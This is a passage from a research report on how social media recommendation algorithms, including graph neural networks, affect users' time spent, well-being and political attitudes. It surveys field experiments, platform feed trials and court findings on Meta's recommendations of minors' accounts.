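where $h$ is the share of harmful content, $a$ is the amount of advertising and $w$ is the cost of time. Harmful content lowers $u$, but it can make further time on the platform more tempting. Somebody may dislike a hostile post, for example, and still want to read the replies.

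Adding harmful content to a platform can lower or raise the total time people spend on it. Some users leave because the platform is no longer worth their time, but those who remain may stay longer. Suppose 100 people each spend 60 minutes a day on a platform. If 10 leave and the other 90 each spend 70 minutes, total time rises from 6,000 to 6,300 minutes a day. The platform can then sell more advertising although no user is better off, and it profits unless advertisers pay much less to appear beside the harmful content.

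A platform that charges a subscription has less reason to show harmful content, because extra minutes of use earn it nothing and such content reduces what people will pay. In an appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe an exception in which people value a platform more when others are active on it, so harmful content that keeps everyone active could raise the fee they accept. They also show that a platform funded by advertising may profit from showing harmful posts while publicly removing some of them, so moderation does not prove that the platform lacks this incentive.

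Competition may not solve the problem. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) also considers a model with a rival platform and a group of "naive" users who ignore the harm when choosing a platform. If most users are naive, the dominant platform earns most by showing as much harmful content as it can. More cautious users move to the rival, which also shows them enough harmful content that they gain nothing from using it. Users as a whole are then no better off than under a monopoly.

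### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much social media use comes from self-control problems. It uses a 2020 field experiment with 1,933 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Snapchat has since described its GNNs, but the experiment's results combine Snapchat with the other five.

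The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using an app less now leads people to use it less later.

Some participants, also chosen at random, could set daily time limits for each app that took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89 per cent set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who always used their phones as they intended would have little reason to pay for a tool that only restricts them. However, the surveys guided participants through setting the limits,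 and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

They then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, and the habits that make them worse, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the falls in use were measured directly. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Participants consistently underestimated their future use, which suggests that the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model predict their own behaviour more accurately than real users do.

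Paying people to cut their use raised an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

Allcott and colleagues value the harm from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform brings its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore use an app more than they would like and still be better off with it.

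The participants were not representative of American adults, and adjusting for this raises the estimate of overuse. Their average age was 34, and none were under 18. The experiment took place before short videos spread across most platforms. It tested limits on whole apps, so it can't show how much of the overuse the recommenders caused.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted to social media, using the economic definition of addiction, which combines habit formation with self-control problems. The DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction. Researchers in different fields still disagree about how to define social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues reply that their definition closely matches the manual's description of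 gambling disorder, in which people persist despite harmful consequences and have difficulty controlling themselves.

But the economic definition sets no minimum level of harm. It could cover someone who habitually watches ten minutes more than intended each evening, which few doctors would call a disorder. Questionnaires can also have a low threshold. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction. One such sign was checking their phones as soon as they woke up, which more than 70 per cent did. About 42 per cent had no wish to change how much they used their phones.

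Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction because their model leaves out how past use changes what people want later. They also doubt that online content should be treated like cigarettes. In their comparison, the host's best response is to notice which foods guests regret eating rather than to stop serving crisps altogether.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In the largest experiments on mood, researchers paid people to stop using an app entirely. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for only the first week. Meta employees were among the researchers, but the independent academics had the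 final say over the analysis and the text.

On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, leaving Facebook brought an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram one of 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Effects of this size would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th and the 51.6th. They are about 22 and 15 per cent as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The economics blog Marginal Revolution headed its 2025 post about the study *Is this a lot or a little?*

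There are several reasons to think that the true harm could be larger:

- People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, as did those who left Facebook with about three quarters of theirs. The experiments therefore mostly compared one app with others, such as TikTok and YouTube.
- Participants left while their friends stayed, so they may have missed out on things. As Allcott and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others suggests that some people would prefer a platform not to exist but use it because everyone else does.
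- Only people willing to leave for $25 a week could take part, which probably excluded those with the strongest attachment to the apps.

Other results suggest that the effect is small. The seven earlier experiments that met the researchers' criteria had much smaller samples and found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, so the estimate shrank as the evidence improved. Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than lighter users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compulsive use is the main source of the harm to mood.

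Effects can also be larger in some groups than on average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram brought an improvement of 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. This matches a common public concern, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, brought larger benefits for people aged 35 and over than for younger users.

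Some of the harm may not come from recommenders. When Facebook spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, according to a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook had no news feed then. Allcott and colleagues caution that the service has changed greatly since, but the finding shows that a social network can affect mental health without an algorithm that ranks posts.

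### Hiding toxic posts

The advertising argument holds only if some content keeps people's attention while making them worse off. To look for such content, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a desktop browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group of them. Its threshold was meant to capture anything that three in ten people would call toxic, and it hid 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies.

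When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, users spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook, a fall of 9 per cent. They saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter. Toxic content therefore holds attention, and a platform that removed it would probably lose revenue. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports a similar pattern in a trial on X, where people with cleaner feeds spent less time and gave fewer likes. But hiding toxic posts did not necessarily reduce people's total time online, because users in the Facebook and Twitter experiment spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit.

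The researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether toxic content makes people worse off. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. They found some evidence that participants wanted more after a hateful post than after a neutral one, but swearing made no difference, and participants found the post with swearing more entertaining than its milder version. Only some toxic content therefore seems to fit the model.

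*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that hid toxic posts for some of 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, again for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

Loneliness also increased, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think this may explain the harm. Hostile posts often come from people users know, and hiding those posts also hides what these people are arguing about. The harm was greater for users who saw more posts from ordinary people and fewer from big accounts. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Hiding a similar amount of harmless content at random had no effect on mental health, so gaps in the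 feed do not explain the harm.

The effect is two and a half times as large as that of leaving Facebook, and in the opposite direction, but it comes from a far smaller sample. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone concludes that toxic posts benefit their readers, but it shows that researchers can't assume an unpleasant post is harmful. In both trials, the extensions removed posts only after the platform had chosen them, so neither trial changed a platform's recommender.

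### Changing the feed

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a small trial, comes closest to isolating the effect of a recommender. Its 88 participants used TikTok for a week with their normal feed, then for a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they used the app less often and for less time, and reported better control over their use, but enjoyed it less. Personalisation may have encouraged use that people found hard to control, or the new feed may have been duller. Everyone had the two feeds in the same order, so some of the change could also have come from taking part in a study.

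Larger trials have compared whole feeds. The Star's *Social media use falls if algorithm based feeds removed study finds* (2023) describes research with Meta in which people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without the ranking algorithm. This is good evidence that the algorithm increases use, but people may have spent less time because they felt less compelled to keep scrolling or because they enjoyed the feed less.

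An experiment on Bluesky also measured enjoyment. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* explains that 2,000 users each received one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts for engagement, another reduced the influence of politically extreme accounts, and the third was chronological. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people whose feed reduced the influence of extreme accounts enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

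This result does not conflict with the one from TikTok, because the TikTok trial removed recommendations that matched users' interests, whereas the Bluesky trial showed users less of a few loud accounts. A platform may therefore be able to rank for something other than engagement without making its feed less enjoyable.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Most of the rankings promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news. Time spent changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rising by 0.32 on X. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences. The project's newsletter article *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*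 suggests that this may be because the team had not tested the rankings with users first, or because news about political opponents is depressing.

These changes were weak because the browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. The extension also started from posts that each platform's own algorithm had selected. The trial therefore tests some adjustments to engagement ranking, but doesn't show how people would feel if a platform stopped ranking for engagement.

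### What is known about GNNs

The only experimental evidence specific to GNNs comes from the companies' own tests, which measured engagement but not self-control or mood. TikTok's gain of 0.133 per cent in time per session would add about ten seconds to two hours of viewing. Even if all ten seconds were compulsive, this one upgrade would explain very little of the 48 minutes a day that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems, though many such upgrades over the years could add up to much more.

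*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) examines whether a recommender could predict overuse from the data available to it, but only in simulations. A company could study real users by building on Allcott and colleagues' distinction between features that people simply enjoy and features that they would reject if they could choose in advance. It could use a GNN to make recommendations for a random half of its users and let all users set their own time limits. If the GNN group watched more and set stricter limits than the other group, the GNN would probably be increasing compulsive use. If the GNN group watched more but set looser limits, the GNN would more likely be giving them something they wanted.

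## Experiments on the political effects of real feeds

Mathematical models and simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to what they see. To test how people do respond, researchers have changed the feeds of some real users and compared those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Some of these trials measured exposure, meaning what appeared on people's screens, and others measured attitudes too. The most common attitude measure was affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers usually asked people to rate their feelings on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is different from the polarisation index in the mathematical models.

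None of the researchers is known to have varied a GNN, so the link to GNNs is unknown for all these studies.

### A voting message that spread between friends

The largest trial tested messages encouraging people to vote, not a recommender. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, 61 million American adults who visited Facebook took part without knowing it. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, 98 per cent of them saw a "social message" at the top of their feed, with pictures of friends who had said that they had voted. The rest saw either a message without the pictures or no message.

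Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, estimated that the message produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 indirectly, through the friends of people who received it. The total is about one additional vote for every 180 users. The effect spread almost entirely between close friends, who were more likely to know each other in person. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the trial in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, although such messages usually have less effect in high-stakes elections.

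Facebook's trial shows that researchers can miss most of an effect if they look only at the people whose own feeds changed. It isn't evidence that a feed can change anyone's mind, because Facebook was asking people to do something most of them already approved of.

### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of accounts, including nearly 2 million daily active ones, on a feed that showed the newest tweets first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Twitter, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to calculate how much additional reach the algorithm gave to different politicians.

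In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more from the algorithm than the mainstream left. In the United States, the algorithm also favoured right-leaning news sources. The study found no evidence for the common belief that the algorithm favoured the far left or far right over moderates.

These results measure exposure, not opinion, and they don't show what caused the pattern. An algorithm with no information about politics could produce it if right-wing politicians' tweets attracted more likes and replies.

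### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta and independent academics ran three trials as part of the collaboration that also produced the large study of leaving Facebook and Instagram. Each trial changed the feeds of consenting users for three months around the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication of the results.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their political knowledge, their affective polarisation and the extremity of their positions on issues did not change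 significantly.

Guess also led the trial in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about the news by the end, but their opinions did not detectably change. Princeton University (2023) quotes Guess as finding "limited evidence" that the changes affected people's political attitudes or their behaviour outside the platforms.

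The third trial, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea that echo chambers polarise people. It began by measuring what American adults saw on Facebook. For the median user, 50.4 per cent of this content came from friends, pages and groups with a similar political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed.

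The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources, political or not, down the feeds of about half of 23,377 users. Like-minded sources' share of the feed fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. Content from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and content from sources with no clear leaning from 25.6 to 35.9 per cent. Users also saw slightly less uncivil content, but they engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts that still reached them.

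None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies, and none was statistically significant.

One reason may be that there was little politics on Facebook. On average, users in the changed group saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 7 per cent of these were political, the difference was only three or four political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues also note that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. An increase might have polarised people more than the reduction moderated them.

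### Facebook's emergency changes

While these trials were running, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking algorithm. The changes were meant to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud by making untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report that these changes also affected the feeds of the control group in the chronological trial.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect using a separate data set from Meta. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, which covers just over half of the trial, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than at other times.

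Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall, applied throughout the trial and affected only the algorithmic feed, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. The true figure could be quite different, because the changes did not apply throughout the trial and the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently.

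In their original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that the results might have differed with another ranking system. Facebook wrote in a memo that it had publicly discussed the emergency measures before and after Election Day. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that the exact timing and effects of most of the changes are still not public. They warn that a company could alter its algorithm to improve its image while researchers are studying it. They don't object to the changes, and University College Dublin quotes their senior author, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, applauding Facebook for making them.

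The criticism affects the findings on exposure more than those on attitudes. With Facebook's usual algorithm, the two feeds would probably have differed less in untrustworthy content, which is no reason to expect a larger difference in attitudes. This argument isn't conclusive, because the emergency changes may have altered other content too. In the trial on like-minded sources, both groups were using Facebook when it made the changes, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it applies to a period when Facebook was unusually cautious.

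### Engagement compared with what users say they want

People may engage with a post because they value it or because it provokes them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate these motives on Twitter in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

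For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all of them in random order, without being told which were which, and rated each one and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the chronological ones.

| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
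|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. This is good evidence that the algorithm was not simply giving people the politics they wanted. The comparison also accounts for whom users followed, unlike earlier studies of emotional tweets.

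Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore be both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results.

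The study measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025) uses the same data to examine which political accounts gained visibility. Right-leaning accounts did, but this may be because they posted more agitating content or received attention from the platform's owner. Both explanations fit the results better than a preference for their politics. Agitating content could also explain some of the advantage that Huszár and colleagues found before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

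### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 trials took the algorithm away from people who had already used it, sometimes for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of giving an algorithmic feed to people who had been using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to keep to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people kept the feed they already used and others switched. X did not take part in the research.

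Before the trial, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for people who kept their old feed and the second for people who switched.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% → 42.5% | 43.3% → 44.3% |
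| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% | 41.0% → 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of views about policies and current events. That would take a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off had no significant effect, although the larger sample for that comparison made a small effect easier to detect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

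A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1 per cent against 14.6 per cent) and a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0 per cent against 32.0 per cent). It had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7 per cent) and a larger share from political activists (27.3 per cent against 21.5 per cent).

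Gauthier and colleagues think the lasting effect comes from the accounts people follow. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The researchers checked what participants would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the trial, and found 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. Switching the algorithm off didn't lead people to unfollow anyone, which may explain why their views stayed the same.

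The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who used each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed had rejected X's default, and they were older and better educated on average than other users. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The shift was also concentrated among Republicans and independents. A new user who gets the algorithmic feed by default might respond differently from existing users of either feed.

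### Reranking hostile and constructive posts

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it can't show which kind of content affects them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title, reports an experiment that changed only one thing. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and marked a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

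Some users saw their normal feeds for three days, then spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the feed. This cut their exposure to such posts by 91 per cent compared with a control group. In a parallel trial, the researchers added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on the 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates were imprecise, with a range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result. Still, two separate groups moved in opposite directions, which makes it less likely that chance explains both results.

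Changing the feed also affected people's anger and sadness while they were scrolling, but no effect appeared in the survey the day after the trial. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in engagement, whereas the published version reported small falls in time spent and likes, according to The Decoder.

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects occur on other platforms and over a longer period. Their five alternative rankings together reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, with little effect on how long people spent on Facebook, Reddit and X. The index combined thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards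 their own.

Two of the rankings individually had statistically significant effects. Adding posts from credible and politically varied news sources reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but the trial was too small to show that it worked less well than the combination.

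Across the five rankings, general trust in other people rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Of the 16,823 people who answered the first survey, about 5,700 answered the one before the election and 3,739 answered the final one. Those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

The trial on Bluesky around the 2024 election used an engagement algorithm that the researchers had built. Northwestern University reports that the algorithm amplified toxic political posts and posts that appealed to emotion, morality and group loyalty. The paper on the trial, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), argues that such a feed distorts people's idea of what political discussion is normally like. People might then become more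 hostile because they think everyone else is.

Referees who reviewed the plan expected any effect on partisan hostility to be smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. They also noted that participants would use new, anonymous accounts without their friends, and so might behave differently from people on a network they already belonged to.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes another 2026 experiment, in which changing how an algorithm selected posts affected the accuracy and polarisation of people's beliefs. The experiment did not use a real platform's feed, so it is weaker evidence of what happens on real platforms.

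### Why the results differ

The table compares the trials that measured attitudes over at least a week on existing platforms. The last column gives the reason the link to GNNs is unknown.

| Trial | Change | Length | Effect on political attitudes | Why the link is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No significant change | Ranking model undisclosed |
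| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshared posts on Facebook | Three months | No detectable change | Ranking model undisclosed |
| Nyhan and colleagues | One third less content from like-minded sources on Facebook | Three months | No measurable change | Ranking model undisclosed |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | On: more conservative views on policy and news; off: no change | No GNN described by X |
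| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down or added | One week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | Language model reordered X's feed |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to six months | Affective polarisation down by 0.027 standard deviations | Language models altered the platforms' feeds |

When Milli and colleagues studied Twitter, its ranker used graph embeddings, but its published code described no message passing. Twitter disclosed too little about its earlier algorithm to show whether the feeds that Huszár and colleagues studied involved a GNN. Facebook's voting message was the same for nearly everyone, so no model had to select it.

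Much of the disagreement disappears when exposure and attitudes are considered separately. Every trial that measured exposure found that the algorithm clearly changed what people saw. Attitudes changed much less, and the results depended partly on how researchers asked about them. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* cites an internal Facebook study which found that even large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general measures of well-being. The study recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. The trial on X fits this pattern, because views on current events changed while party identification did not. Among people who saw fewer hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues also found a larger effect when they asked during scrolling (3.24 degrees) than when they asked after the trial (2.11). Among those who saw more, the two figures were almost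 the same (2.56 and 2.48).

The results of these experiments may depend as much on what the researchers changed as on what they measured. Attitudes stayed the same when Nyhan and colleagues changed whom posts came from, but moved when Piccardi and colleagues changed what posts expressed. Sample size does not explain the difference, since the Facebook trial could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations. But the platforms were very different. Politics made up about 7 per cent of the median Facebook feed in 2020, compared with 32 per cent of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. Part of that gap arises because Piccardi and colleagues defined politics more broadly and recruited people who saw at least some of it. The platforms also have different owners, and an algorithm that favours one side may not continue to do so under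 a new owner.

Three months is short compared with the years that most participants had already spent on these platforms. Nyhan and colleagues say that their trial could not capture effects from earlier use, although people who had joined Facebook recently responded no differently from long-standing users. Longer trials do not clearly show larger effects. Stray and colleagues found an effect no larger than that of a one-week trial on X, though their changes to the feed were weaker because the extension did not work on phones. They suspect that six months was long enough for people to adjust fully to the new rankings, but the trial doesn't show how growing up with such rankings would affect someone.

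Each trial in the table also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of a platform's users. As Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and journalists might start writing for the new algorithm. Friends might also influence each other, as they did with the voting message. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make their rankings work better across a whole platform. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning, a divisive algorithm would do more harm than these trials can measure.

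### Which findings apply to GNNs

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party. This effect seems to come from the posts themselves rather than the type of model that ranked them, so a GNN trained on likes and replies would probably have the same effect if it put the same posts at the top of a feed.

None of these trials shows that a GNN would choose the same posts. The comparison of LightGCN with matrix factorisation suggests that message passing makes recommendations slightly narrower, by up to six percentage points on past data. If narrower recommendations on a political network meant more content from like-minded people, the Facebook trial would suggest a small effect on attitudes, at least in the short term. That trial offers little evidence about a GNN that favoured hostile posts.

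The voting message spread mainly through close friends, but the weights an attention-based GNN learns don't necessarily show who influences whom. The GNN learns them by predicting behaviour such as accepting a friend suggestion, and a person might add a former classmate as a friend but ignore the classmate's politics.

Gauthier and colleagues found that a few weeks of recommendations on X changed whom people followed. This may be the most relevant finding for platforms that use GNNs. If a platform's GNN used follows as edges, each new follow would also change the embeddings of that user and of nearby users in the graph, and so affect later recommendations. This could make a political shift last longer or spread further. Snapchat and VK use GNNs directly to suggest friends, which also adds connections, but the companies' published tests measured friendships and activity, not political views.

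## What internal documents, courts and regulators have established

The companies' published tests of GNNs measured friendships, clicks and viewing time, but not harm. Lawsuits and official investigations have uncovered other measurements that companies had not published. Some of these measurements concern children, whom the largest field experiments left out.

The strength of this evidence depends on its source. A complaint contains one side's allegations. An internal document records what an employee measured or believed at the time. A court's finding follows a trial at which both sides presented evidence. The European findings against TikTok and Meta are still preliminary, and the companies can contest them.

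### Extremist groups on Facebook

In May 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported on a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Lee had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. According to the presentation, 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools.

Facebook could draw on a record of how members reached a group, which outside researchers rarely have. But the figure counts joins, so someone who joined five such groups counts five times. It also does not show how many people would have found the groups by themselves, or whether joining changed their views.

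It is unknown whether Facebook used a GNN to recommend groups at the time, but it probably did not. The presentation predates GraphSAGE by a year and Pinterest's account of PinSage by two. Much simpler methods can have the same effect, such as suggesting a group because many of its members also belong to one the user has joined. Facebook stopped recommending political groups to American users before the 2020 election, which did not require a new model, and said in January 2021 that it would keep them out of recommendations for the long term.

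### Adults and children on Instagram and Facebook

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. He alleged, among other things, that its recommendation systems steered children's accounts towards predatory adults and networks trading in exploitative content, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's summary in *State of New Mexico v. Meta*. Meta denied this. Its lawyer, Kevin Huff, told jurors that Meta designs its apps to connect friends and family, "not to try to connect predators", according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

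*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge's ruling of 6 August in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, quotes several internal records. An Instagram document from June 2019 reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Tests that month found that users who followed minors' accounts were recommended similar accounts, along with photos of teenagers. In a chat from October 2020, an employee said that People You May Know was responsible for 80 per cent of "violating adult/minor connections".

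The court accepted the core of the allegation, finding that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators, and vice versa, when the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, had testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", whatever those interests are.

The two percentages are less informative than they look. The court gives no figure for other adults to compare with the 26 per cent, so it is hard to tell how strongly Instagram favoured teenagers in its suggestions to groomers in particular. The 80 per cent comes from a chat message that does not show how it was calculated. It is also the share of harmful connections that came from People You May Know, not the share of its suggestions that led to harmful connections. If the feature produced 800 out of 1,000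 harmful connections, it might also have produced millions of harmless ones. That would not make the 800 acceptable, but the figure does not measure how risky a typical suggestion was.

These records don't include the type of model used, so it is unknown whether the systems involved were GNNs. Meta's engineers have mentioned a GNN in production for recommending videos in 2026, but that doesn't show how the company suggested people to users in 2019.

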